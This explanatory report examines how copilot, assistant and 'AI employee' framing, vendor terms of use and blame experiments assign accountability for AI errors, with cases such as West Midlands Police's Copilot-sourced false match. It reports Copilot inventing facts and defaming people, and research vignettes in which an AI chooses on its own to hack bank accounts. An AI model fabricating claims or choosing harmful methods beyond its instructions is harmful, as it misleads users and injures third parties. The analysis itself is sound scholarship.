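# How Copilot and Assistant Framing Assigns Accountability for AI-Caused Errors

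## What copilot and assistant framing means, and what accountability involves

Copilot framing means presenting an AI system as a helper to a person in command. Companies sell these systems as copilots, assistants or driver aids, which implies that the software drafts, searches or steers while the person decides. Since whoever makes a decision normally answers for it, the names also imply that the person is accountable for mistakes. Being accountable for an error can mean having to explain it, taking the blame, paying for the harm, or losing a job or a licence over it.

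In an October 2025 report for Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on large public events, West Midlands Police assessed the risk of admitting Israeli fans to a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report said Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Andy Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the episode for the Home Secretary in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told him that the force had used no AI to prepare the report, but another interviewee from the force said the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot. Guildford has since admitted that his subordinates used Copilot and failed to check what it produced, according to Gizmodo's *British Police Used Microsoft Copilot for Faulty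 Report That Led to Ban*.

Three parties might be held accountable for the match that never happened. Microsoft is the vendor, the company that builds or sells the system. West Midlands Police is the deployer, the organization that uses the system in its own work or offers it to its customers. The staff member who ran the search is the user, the person who gives the system its task or receives its output.

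So far the consequences have fallen on the force and its people. The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination* reports that Guildford retired under intense pressure to resign and that his temporary successor suspended the use of Copilot. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has reached no findings, and Microsoft's role is outside its remit because it oversees the police. Across British policing, users "remain accountable for any content generated by Copilot", according to the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI*.

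The harm done by the false match is less clear than the headlines suggest. The advisory group advised a ban on away fans on 16 October, eight days before the report, at a meeting where the police did not mention the false match. Cooke thinks the report's inaccuracies were already in the commanders' minds by then, but he traces only one of the eight he lists to Copilot. Most of the others exaggerated what Dutch police had told the force about an earlier match in Amsterdam, and he attributes the general slant to confirmation bias. An "AI-caused error" is often one of several bad inputs to a document that people wanted to believe.

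### How the copilot name spread

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software code, introduced GitHub Copilot in 2021. In a short history of the name, Microsoft describes the product as an "AI pair programmer" that helped developers write code and catch errors. In pair programming, two people share one screen, and one checks while the other types. Microsoft extended the name to office work with Microsoft 365 Copilot, announced on 16 March 2023, and soon applied it to its search engine, its browser and Windows.

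Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, explained the choice that December to the NPR host Steve Inskeep, in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses the promise and potential perils of AI*. He said the one big design decision was "to think about this as a copilot, not as an autopilot", so that the human stays in control and treats the output as a first draft. He also said, "Humans have to do their job too." Inskeep had tried the product beforehand, and it had produced a false claim that Nadella had published a book of poems. Nadella answered that vendors should teach people to correct mistakes and that the technology should improve. He also accepted some responsibility on the company's behalf, saying that producers have to take "initial responsibility" for the safety standards around their products.

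Microsoft Design's *Behind the design*, an essay on the 365 launch, had linked control to blame more directly, saying that more user control brings more user responsibility. The designers attached two conditions that others tend to omit when they repeat the idea. People have to understand what the model can and cannot do, and the maker has to set limits on harmful uses. The designers also proposed "intentional friction", such as a prompt that asks users, before they share a Copilot summary, whether anyone has checked the facts. On their account, the user's responsibility depends partly on work by the vendor.

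By 2025 the division of roles had become a slogan. Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, wrote "You are the pilot and you make the calls" in *Celebrating 50 years of Microsoft and our AI future*. The post introduced a Copilot that could buy concert tickets and arrange a ride home. He also called the product a companion, a world-class researcher and an impartial shopping partner, labels that do not obviously cast the user as a pilot.

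In February 2026 GitHub (2026) released a version of Copilot for the command line, the text window in which programmers type instructions. It has an Autopilot mode that runs commands and edits files "without stopping for approval". Users can still choose to approve every action. They can also go further and hand a task to a remote version of Copilot, which, according to GitHub's documentation, keeps working after they shut down their own machine and leaves a draft of its changes. Autopilot, the term rejected in Nadella's 2023 contrast with copilot, is now a setting in a product still called Copilot.

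### The aviation comparison

Microsoft explains the metaphor by describing a copilot as a second trained professional who assists the pilot in command, shares control of the airplane, and can take over if the pilot cannot continue.

The comparison with aviation holds for the person in charge. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it, however good the copilot is. A user who signs a Copilot-drafted report is in roughly the same position.

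The copilot metaphor fits the software much less well than it fits the user, who takes the captain's role. A human copilot holds a licence from an outside body that has tested the copilot's competence and can take the licence away. Airlines train copilots to speak up when the captain is making a mistake. A copilot who performs badly can also face discipline, a lawsuit or the loss of a career, so the captain has final authority but does not bear the consequences alone. Software has no licence or career to lose, and it can challenge the user only in a limited way. In Copilot's plan mode, for instance, the programmer gets clarifying questions before Copilot writes any code. But a question about what the user wants is a weaker check than a colleague's objection that the plan is wrong, and a system that produces a false statement fluently may give no sign that anything needs challenging.

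In office work, the roles in Microsoft's last point, about taking over, are reversed. A human copilot is there in case the captain fails, whereas the user of a Copilot search or draft is there in case the software fails. This is much closer to how a pilot works with an autopilot, watching the machine do the work and having to notice when it goes wrong.

### From tool to "AI employee"

"Copilot" is one of several labels for AI. In *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan (2025) sorts the ways people talk about AI by how much agency each gives the machine. Describing AI as a competitor shifts agency from people to machines or, as she adds, to whoever designs and controls the machines. Describing it as a collaborator credits both sides with agency. She rejects this description because full collaboration requires partners who can bear comparable moral responsibility. She prefers "tool", which leaves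 the person in control.

"Copilot" fits more than one of her categories, because the promise that the user is in control belongs with tools, but the word itself means a colleague. Vendors' labels can be listed by what they suggest in ordinary speech, though none has legal force by itself.

| Label | Who seems to decide | Who seems to answer for an error |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The person, throughout | The person, or the maker if the tool is defective |
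| Assistant | The person, who sets the task and accepts the result | The person who accepted the work |
| Copilot | The person, with software that shares the work | Mainly the person, as the one in command |
| Agent | The person chooses the goal, and the software chooses the steps | Unclear: whoever delegated the task, the deployer or the vendor |
| "AI employee" | The software, within a role that an organization gives it | The software, in casual speech; in law, people and companies |

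An experiment on blame has tested the last label, and it is covered with the other evidence on labels. A label can stay the same while the machine's share of the decisions changes. A Copilot that waits for approval at every step and a Copilot that works through the night belong in different rows of the table. Engineers have a better measure of the machine's share, a ten-level scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). It runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything without human input. Margaryan's preferred word, "tool", has the same weakness as the other labels. She may be right that no machine acts with forethought or intention, but nobody can tell from the word whether a person approved a purchase the system made.

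### What it means to answer for an error

People often run together four things when they ask who is responsible, and the Birmingham case keeps them fairly distinct.

Moral blame is the judgment that someone acted badly. The pressure on Guildford to resign was largely of this sort and did not depend on a tribunal. Legal liability is an obligation that a court can enforce, usually to pay for harm. It requires a claimant who suffered harm the law recognizes, but a company can be liable without having done anything most people would call wrong. Professional discipline concerns fitness to do a job. The IOPC's investigation could end in a misconduct hearing whether or not the false match caused anyone a financial loss. The duty to explain is an obligation to give a true account of what happened to someone entitled to ask, and a person can have this duty without deserving blame. Guildford owed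 such an account to the parliamentary committee that questioned him on 6 January 2026, where he repeated that the force had not used AI.

Legal liability comes in several forms. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the careless party owed a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take such care not to harm particular people, such as a doctor's patients. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers answer for harm from defective products. It is often a form of strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Vicarious liability makes one legal person answer for another's wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence at work.

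Copilot framing matters more in negligence cases than under strict product liability. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done, so a vendor that has told users they are in command and should check everything can argue that the user was the careless party. Microsoft's terms of use make a version of that message part of a contract. The argument has less force under strict product liability, where the main issue is whether the product was defective, although a vendor can still point to its warnings. Calling software an employee does not make a company vicariously liable for its errors, because software is not a legal person. A claimant would have to find a wrong by a human being or a company.

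### Moral crumple zones

A person formally in command of an automated system may have little control over it in practice. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a human operator a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over how it behaved. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human's.

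One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without airspeed, so the flight computers handed primary control to the pilots and withdrew the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. A stall begins when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air reaches about 10 degrees. The plane reached 41 degrees, at which point the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one stage one was pushing while the other pulled.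 The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators blamed a combination of causes, including the sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports led with the pilots and mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish traces this emphasis to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the human the specified time to take over. By that standard this one had not malfunctioned, which left the crew as the only part of the system that could have failed. Yet the same automation had done most of their flying, so the two junior pilots had little practice at flying by hand when they suddenly had to.

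She says the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover, and she does not claim that they flew well. She also does not think the operator always gets the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press coverage and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and their coverage, mostly American, and she leaves legal liability aside. She shows that the pattern occurs and proposes a mechanism for it, but her evidence cannot show how common the pattern is.

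Office software also differs from her cases in what its makers say about mistakes. Early publicity for Airbus's computer-controlled jets promised a plane clever enough to guard against the pilot's mistakes, whereas Microsoft says that Copilot makes mistakes and that the user must catch them. This is more honest, and a user who has been warned is better placed to check the output. But the warning also makes it easier to blame the user afterwards, whether or not they had the time, information or skill to check. Users who have formal authority without those things have only nominal control, and the fairness of copilot framing depends a good deal on how often users are in that position.

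The Birmingham staff member does not look like a clear case of it. Checking whether two football clubs had ever played each other takes a minute or so, and there was no emergency. The blame also did not stop at the nearest operator, since the investigation extends to the former chief constable. Accountability is harder to assign when the user could not reasonably have caught the error and nobody further up did anything plainly wrong. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm caused by a system that people made and used.

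## Terms of use that pass errors to the user

Unlike a product name, a contract can make someone liable. Vendors write into their terms of use the idea that the user is in command, and people accept those terms by using the product. Microsoft (2025) did this in its terms for the consumer version of Copilot, which took effect on 24 October 2025 and open with a greeting that calls the product "your personal AI companion".

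### Microsoft's consumer terms, step by step

Suppose a tenant in Leeds asks Copilot for the deadline to challenge a rent increase. Copilot gives her a date a week too late, so she misses the deadline and pays several hundred pounds more over the year. Almost every part of Copilot's terms of use makes it harder for her to get that money from Microsoft.

Microsoft first warns users that Copilot can make mistakes and that a response may seem convincing but be incomplete or inaccurate. If the tenant complains that the date was wrong, Microsoft can reply that it never promised her a correct date.

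The warning comes with a duty to "always use your judgment and check the information you get from Copilot" before deciding or acting. This turns Nadella's point that humans have to do their job too into an obligation. It lets Microsoft argue that the tenant caused her own loss by acting on a date she hadn't looked up.

Microsoft also disclaims any warranty, a promise about a product that the buyer can sue over if it is false. Without one, the tenant can't win just by proving that the answer was wrong. She has to show that Microsoft broke a duty that the law imposes regardless of what the contract says.

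The Copilot terms rely on the Microsoft Services Agreement, the general contract for the company's consumer products, to limit damages. The UK edition excludes indirect losses, such as lost profit, unless Microsoft was at least grossly negligent or acted wilfully. The 2023 US edition also capped damages for direct losses at one month's fee, or $10 if the service was free. Hardly anyone would bring even a strong claim for $10, and US users can't easily pool their claims because they agree to arbitration and give up class actions.

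Finally, the consumer terms include an indemnity, in which the user promises to cover Microsoft's losses from a claim. If the tenant posts a false Copilot answer about her landlord's criminal record and the landlord sues Microsoft, the company could ask her to pay its legal fees.

The UK agreement comes closest to requiring users to act as the pilot. Users promise not to let AI services make decisions that could seriously affect someone's finances, job prospects or legal position "without appropriate human oversight". A landlord who let Copilot choose between applicants, and never looked at the applications, would break this promise.

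The terms are harshest on what Microsoft calls Actions, the automated tasks that Copilot carries out at a user's request: "you are solely responsible for those Actions and any results or consequences." The case for making users check Copilot's work is much weaker here. A user can correct a draft before it does any harm, but if Copilot buys concert tickets for the wrong night, the user has no chance to catch the error first unless the product stops for approval. Microsoft also tells shoppers to take purchase disputes to the merchant, who in this case would have done nothing wrong.

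### "For entertainment purposes only"

In early April 2026, people on social media noticed another sentence in the same terms: "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." Microsoft followed it with advice not to rely on Copilot for anything important. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasted the clause with Microsoft's years of marketing Copilot as a serious tool for work.

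A Microsoft spokesperson told PCMag that the phrase "for entertainment purposes only" was "legacy language" from Copilot's beginnings as a search companion in Bing, and that the company would change it in the next update. This explanation is partly right, since versions going back to 2023 had similar wording, according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*. But the older text said "for entertainment purposes", and Microsoft added "only" when it rewrote and reorganized the terms in October 2025.

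The critics also overreached a little. The $30 in The Next Web's headline is the monthly price per user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, and the article acknowledges that the clause does not apply to it. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* points out that Microsoft's spokesperson seems to have missed the same distinction.

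Microsoft gave no date for the new wording in its statement. Microsoft (2026) revised the umbrella agreement with effect from 30 September, and its summary of the changes includes a new name for the Copilot section and a clearer account of which versions that section covers. The summary does not cover the entertainment clause, which is in the separate Copilot terms, and it is unclear whether Microsoft has since removed the clause. Removing it would make little difference to the tenant, who would still have a duty to check, no warranty and an indemnity to honour.

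Microsoft has merged its consumer and business Copilot apps into one that holds both work and personal accounts (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*). Office Watch warns in *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026) that people will more easily paste company material into a personal chat. An employee who does this probably also puts the question under the consumer terms, which allow personal use only, instead of the employer's agreement.

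### What business customers get

A buyer can't tell from the name Copilot which contract applies. The consumer terms do not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot unless Microsoft applies them to a particular app or service. Businesses instead have Microsoft's Product Terms and a data protection addendum, which Office Watch calls a "famously byzantine labyrinth". GitHub Copilot has a third set of terms. Since 5 March 2026, GitHub has used its own generative AI terms, which Microsoft describes as similar to Microsoft's.

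Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises business customers, but not consumers, that it will defend them against copyright suits over Copilot's output and pay any judgment, provided they have used the product's safeguards. This coverage can change. According to *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, in June Microsoft dropped a copyright designation for Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom assistants, without announcing the change.

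An indemnity covers only the kind of claim it names, and most factual errors never produce a copyright claim. The football match that West Midlands Police described never took place, but the description didn't copy anybody's work. If a consultancy gives a client a market forecast with a false figure from Copilot, the client's claim will be for negligence or breach of contract, which Microsoft's copyright indemnity doesn't cover. If the consultancy uses the figure in its own budget, it bears the loss itself, because there is no outside claim for Microsoft to take over.

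Vendors have a reason to treat copyright risk and factual errors differently. Copyright risk comes largely from the training data and filters, which the vendor chose and the customer can't inspect. The harm from a factual error depends much more on what the customer does with it, since the same wrong figure could be harmless in a pub quiz and ruinous in a construction bid. But the vendor also built the model that produced the wrong figure, so the difference in treatment has more to do with how well a vendor can predict its losses than with whose product went wrong.

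Businesses also face caps on damages, since software contracts commonly limit the vendor's total liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. At $30 per user a month, a firm with 100 Copilot users pays $36,000 a year, and one wrong number in a large bid could cost many times that. Insurance may not cover the difference, because some insurers now exclude losses involving AI. Customers who try unfinished products have even less protection. Microsoft's *Terms of Use* for a preview of the Copilot APIs, which let other software use Copilot, offer the service "as-is" and leave the risk with the customer.

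Other large vendors' consumer terms follow the same pattern in milder language. ITPro quotes xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, asking users not to rely on output "as the sole source of truth" or as professional advice, and finds the same language in OpenAI's terms. Anthropic warns that its Claude models' outputs may be inaccurate and that their actions may contain errors. The xAI and OpenAI wording allows for using an answer alongside another source. In its October 2025 terms, Microsoft told users not to rely on Copilot for important advice at all, which is hard to reconcile with selling it as an assistant.

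### Why vendors want the user to check

A common principle in the economics of accident law is to put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For many AI errors, that person is the user. Microsoft can't tell whether a question about a lethal dose comes from a nurse or a novelist. The user knows what the answer is for and how much harm a mistake would do, and often knows where to find the official figure. If vendors had to pay for every wrong answer, they would probably charge more or refuse to discuss medicine and law, and people who use such answers sensibly would lose out.

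Vendors also lose customers over errors. In Recon Analytics surveys cited by The Next Web, 44.2% of people who had stopped using Copilot gave distrust of its answers as the main reason.

This argument works well for football fixtures, which anyone can look up, but it is weaker when people ask a question because they don't know the subject. Someone who receives a plausible but false account of a rare drug interaction may have nothing to compare it with. Vendors can see the same mistake turn up in thousands of conversations, which no single user can do. Microsoft even asks users, in its terms, to report errors to the company. The economists' principle therefore implies that the vendor should bear the cost of some mistakes, but the consumer terms assign it almost none.

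### Walters v. OpenAI

Warnings to users can also protect a vendor from lawsuits by people who have never used its product. In May 2023 a journalist asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint. ChatGPT wrongly described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. It appears to have been the first defamation lawsuit over a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

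The court refused to dismiss the case against OpenAI in January 2024, according to a filing in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025). On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, meaning that no disputed fact needed a trial.

Cason's first reason was that a statement can defame someone only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that she considered a reader in the journalist's position. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her as saying that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. He also admitted that he had not believed the summary. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) treats both this admission and the disclaimers as central.

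She added that Walters would have lost even if the journalist had taken the summary as fact. US law requires a public figure to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that Walters could not meet that standard. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI, also lists several independent grounds for the ruling, so the warnings were only one of the reasons OpenAI won.

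Walters had not agreed to anything in that conversation, so the warnings did not bind him as a contract would, but they counted as evidence of how the journalist would have understood the words. This seems hard on people in Walters's position, who get no warning and no chance to check. But the case was easy for OpenAI because the only reader in evidence recognised the mistake. If an employer believed a similar falsehood about a job applicant and turned her down, OpenAI could still point to its warnings, but not to a sceptical reader. The applicant, as a private person, would also usually not have to prove actual malice. The ruling also came from a Georgia trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts.

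### Where the terms stop working

A contract's damages cap generally binds only the people who agreed to it. A consultancy's client has not accepted Microsoft's cap, and neither has a stranger described as a criminal in Copilot's output. Deployers can also be liable to outsiders, as Air Canada was to a passenger in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* after its chatbot gave him wrong information. The vendor's terms may still affect who ultimately pays, since an indemnity lets the vendor seek reimbursement from the user, but few individuals could cover a large judgment.

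Outsiders sometimes have better options than a defamation suit. In August 2024, Copilot falsely described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as a convicted child abuser and fraudster, and gave out his home address. It had apparently confused him with the people whose trials he had covered. The Next Web reports that Microsoft blocked queries about him after a data protection complaint.

Consumer law protects users from some of the terms they have agreed to. In the UK agreement, Microsoft accepts that it must provide its services with reasonable care and skill, and it does not try to exclude liability for failing to. It then offers the services "as is" and "with all faults". It also remains liable for negligence that causes injury or death. The tenant in Leeds therefore has more protection than the disclaimers in capital letters suggest. But she would still have to show that Microsoft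 had been careless, and one wrong date from a system known to make mistakes wouldn't prove that.

A company that encourages reliance in its marketing but forbids it in the small print can also be accused of misleading people. Regulators can pursue misleading marketing whatever the contract says, as California's did over Tesla's use of the name Autopilot. The word "copilot" is safer for a vendor because it implies that the product helps while the user stays in charge, which is fairly consistent with a duty to check. Suleyman has also described the same product as a "world-class researcher", which fits poorly with that duty.

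## How the label changes blame and checking

A contract determines who pays for an error only when somebody brings a claim, and most mistakes with AI at work never lead to one. A manager finds a wrong figure, asks whose fault it was, and checks the next document more or less carefully as a result. Researchers have begun to test whether an AI system's name or role changes how people assign blame and how well they check its output.

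### AI agents on the organization chart

Some companies now go further than calling AI a copilot. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026). Of these, 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organization or workflow charts. The managers came from a commercial network of experts, and about 85% were in the US, so the figures don't describe companies in general. The labels also overlap, since 76% of the managers whose companies list AI agents on a chart said their organization presents AI as a tool as well.

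An "AI employee" often runs on the same software as any other AI agent, but the company has given it a standing role. The researchers illustrate this with an invented finance agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders and schedules routine invoices for payment, but a human manager must sign off before any money leaves the company.

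An AI's role can change how people talk about its mistakes. One manager told the researchers that an AI's error is "not on you as a human, it's on the technology." In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass recounts another interview, about an agent named Kevin. When something went wrong, people at the company would ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

### The document-review experiment

Wiles and her co-authors, who work at Boston Consulting Group's research institute, then tested whether the label changes what managers do. They invited all 1,261 managers from the survey to a second session in January 2026. Of these, 857 took part and 813 passed an attention check.

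Each manager had 20 minutes to find errors that the researchers had planted in five documents. HR managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budgets. Everyone in a field got the same documents, but the introduction varied. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the department's chart. The rest read that a human employee named Alex had written them.

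Afterwards the managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the AI system and their organization's leaders. They also chose whether to ask for another reviewer. Nearly everyone asked when asking carried no penalty, so the researchers added a version in which managers gained reward tickets if they asked for help after catching fewer than half the errors, and lost tickets if they asked after catching more than half.

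Across the whole sample, calling the AI an employee had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Managers caught about 41% of the errors whether they thought the drafts came from a tool or from ALEX-3, the AI employee. Out of 100 accountability points, they assigned themselves about 59 with the tool and 58 with the AI employee.

Wiles and colleagues found that the label made a difference among managers whose own companies list AI agents on a chart, but changed little among managers at other companies. In the first group, the score for catching errors was about 16% lower with ALEX-3 than with the tool, a drop of 7 points from 44 out of 100. This score, called F1, combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. These managers also put about 9 fewer points of accountability on themselves and about 8 more on the AI.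 In the version with stakes, their requests for extra review rose by 22 percentage points from 50%.

They argue that the label affects people only if it is believable. A manager who works with an AI listed on the org chart may treat its draft as somebody else's work, while one who has never seen such a listing may take "AI employee" as a figure of speech. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares this to naming a spreadsheet Steve and coming to believe that Steve made the mistake.

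That explanation is plausible but incomplete. A draft by the human Alex was also someone else's work, yet managers did not check it significantly worse than they checked the tool's draft. Something about an AI employee in particular seems to have made them check less carefully. Wiles suggests that managers assume their organization wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee, but they could presumably assume the same about a new human hire.

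### How far to trust the subgroup result

The 16% figure depends on a comparison that the researchers could not fully randomize. They assigned the labels at random, but companies had already decided whether to put AI on a chart. The companies that put it there tend to be larger, and their managers use AI more often. The researchers checked whether daily AI use, company size or working in the technology industry could account for the pattern, and none of them reproduced it.

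The group was also small. The draft doesn't give its size, but it had roughly 190 managers, or about 60 for each label, if the survey's 23% held among participants. The difference between these managers and the rest was significant at the 1% level for requests for review, the 5% level for catching errors, and only the 10% level for blame. The appendix also complicates the claim that blame shifted only at companies with AI on the chart, because the AI employee label moved about 5.5 points of accountability to the AI at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees.

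A researcher who tries enough subgroups will usually find an effect in one of them, so it matters whether the team planned this split in advance. The public registration (Bedard, 2026, in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) lists the three labels and the main outcomes but doesn't mention organization charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. The split follows naturally from the researchers' theory, which counts in its favour, but outsiders can't confirm that the theory came first.

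The introductions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group had supposedly only recently started using the AI, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. The human Alex had been there just as long, so time on the team can't be the whole explanation. About a quarter of the tool group also gave the wrong answer when asked who had drafted the documents. Such confusion tends to hide real effects and may partly explain why the overall result was null.

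The requests for extra review can be interpreted more charitably than in Wiles's comment to HCAMag that managers were "kicking it down the road". The draft also measures whether managers asked for help when they needed it, meaning when they had caught few errors. At companies with AI on the chart, the AI employee label improved the match between asking for help and needing it by about 17 percentage points. Many of these managers seem to have reviewed poorly and then correctly asked for another review. This is still expensive for an employer, since a second person has to do the work, but it is much better than signing off on the errors.

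Some public accounts leave out the condition about organization charts. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, describes the drop in checking as affecting everyone who reviewed the AI employee's work. BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) also omits the condition when it says that managers who reviewed such work caught 18% fewer errors. The 18% may refer to a different measure, since in the March draft the share of errors that the affected managers found fell by about 7 points from 37%, a relative drop of 19%. Rogelberg also says the label made people more worried about losing their jobs, but the experiment found no such effect. That link came from the survey, where it could have other causes.

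All the detailed numbers come from that March 2026 draft, which the researchers marked as preliminary. HCAMag reports that a version with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, came out in July, and gives the same 16% with the same condition.

Wiles recommends that companies using AI agents have a named person own each agent and answer for what it does. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, advises treating agents more like employees, but he also wants defined roles and explicit accountability, with humans still responsible for oversight. He and Wiles therefore mostly disagree about the metaphor. The experiment doesn't show whether a named owner would undo the harm from the label, because none of its groups had one.

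### When the partner is an AI

A company may worry that staff will blame the AI for errors, and staff may worry that they will be blamed for the AI's errors. The second worry also has experimental support. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people from Prolific, an online panel. Participants read a short invented story about a two-member team that processes bank loans, made up of either a person and an AI system or two people. In the story, an investigation found that the team had made a mistake but did not establish which member had caused it.

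Participants divided responsibility between the two team members on a scale from 0 to 100. In some studies they imagined being on the team, and in others they judged someone else.

| Study | Mistake | Person being judged | Human's share with an AI partner | Human's share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | Falsified client finances | Someone else | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 |
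| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Loans that clients couldn't repay | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |

People gave the human 7 to 14 more points when the partner was an AI. The paper gives two values for one average in the second study, so the largest gap could be 13. The effect was about as large for a filing error as for falsified finances, and it held when participants judged themselves, although most people would rather blame someone else.

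In the first study, people with an AI partner blamed themselves more than they would have with a human colleague, but not more than they blamed the AI. They took slightly less than half of the responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the explanation is autonomy, meaning how freely each member seems to choose what to do. People see an AI as working within limits others have set, so they assume the person had the real choice. In the second study, autonomy ratings statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have adjusted their view of the AI to fit the blame they had already assigned. The researchers also tested whether people took more blame because the AI threatened their self-worth or because they saw less of a mind in it, and found no support for either idea.

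The studies were not preregistered, and every vignette was about bank loans. The scale covered only the two team members, so participants couldn't use it to blame the company that built the AI or the bank that bought it. If people think software can't be responsible for anything, such a scale pushes them toward blaming the human.

The researchers treat an even split of blame as the correct answer, since the story gives no reason to blame either member. This is debatable because a bank that puts a loan officer beside an AI usually expects the officer to catch its mistakes. A reader could reasonably assume that the officer had a duty to check the AI's work, which two equal colleagues wouldn't owe each other. The finding resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but isn't a clear example because the stories don't specify how much control the person had.

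### Why these results are compatible

The two sets of experiments compare different things, so their results don't conflict, even though one finds blame moving from people to AI and the other finds the opposite. Wiles and her co-authors tested what happens when the same AI is presented as an employee instead of a tool, while Nyilasy and his co-authors tested what happens when an AI replaces a human colleague.

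Both effects could occur in the same office. Suppose a loan officer would take 50 points of blame beside a human colleague and 62 beside an AI tool. If the bank then made the tool an "employee" and the officer's share fell to 54, the label would have moved blame to the AI, and the officer would still carry more than beside a human. (These numbers are invented.)

The document-review experiment included a human employee, so it offers a rough check. Managers kept about 59 points for themselves when the draft came from an AI tool and about 56 when it came from the human Alex. Nyilasy's team would predict a difference in this direction, but it is too small to rule out chance. The tests also differ somewhat, because Alex was a subordinate, while the loan team's two members worked side by side.

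### Who chose the harmful act

The loan stories don't specify who made the bad decision. Carro and Lagnado (2026) specified this in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In their vignettes, a user talks to an AI system, the system hacks bank accounts, and people lose money. They varied how much the AI had decided for itself. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate 0-to-100 scales, so they could blame both heavily.

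When the user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 87 on average and the AI's at 47. When the user only asked it to make money and the AI chose to hack, the user's rating fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The ratings hardly changed further when the AI also set the goal. People seem to base blame much more on who chose the harmful method than on who set the goal.

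The version in which the user asks only for money matches what vendors usually call an agent. If people judge real cases the same way, a user who hands over a whole task will get less blame than one who dictates each step. Much of the blame would go to the software instead, creating what Wiles and her co-authors call an "accountability wedge", a gap between who seems responsible and who can face consequences.

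This also fits the loan studies. When people aren't told who decided, they assume the human did. Once a story says that the AI decided, they are willing to blame the AI, though less than they would blame a person. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack. The human's blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice.

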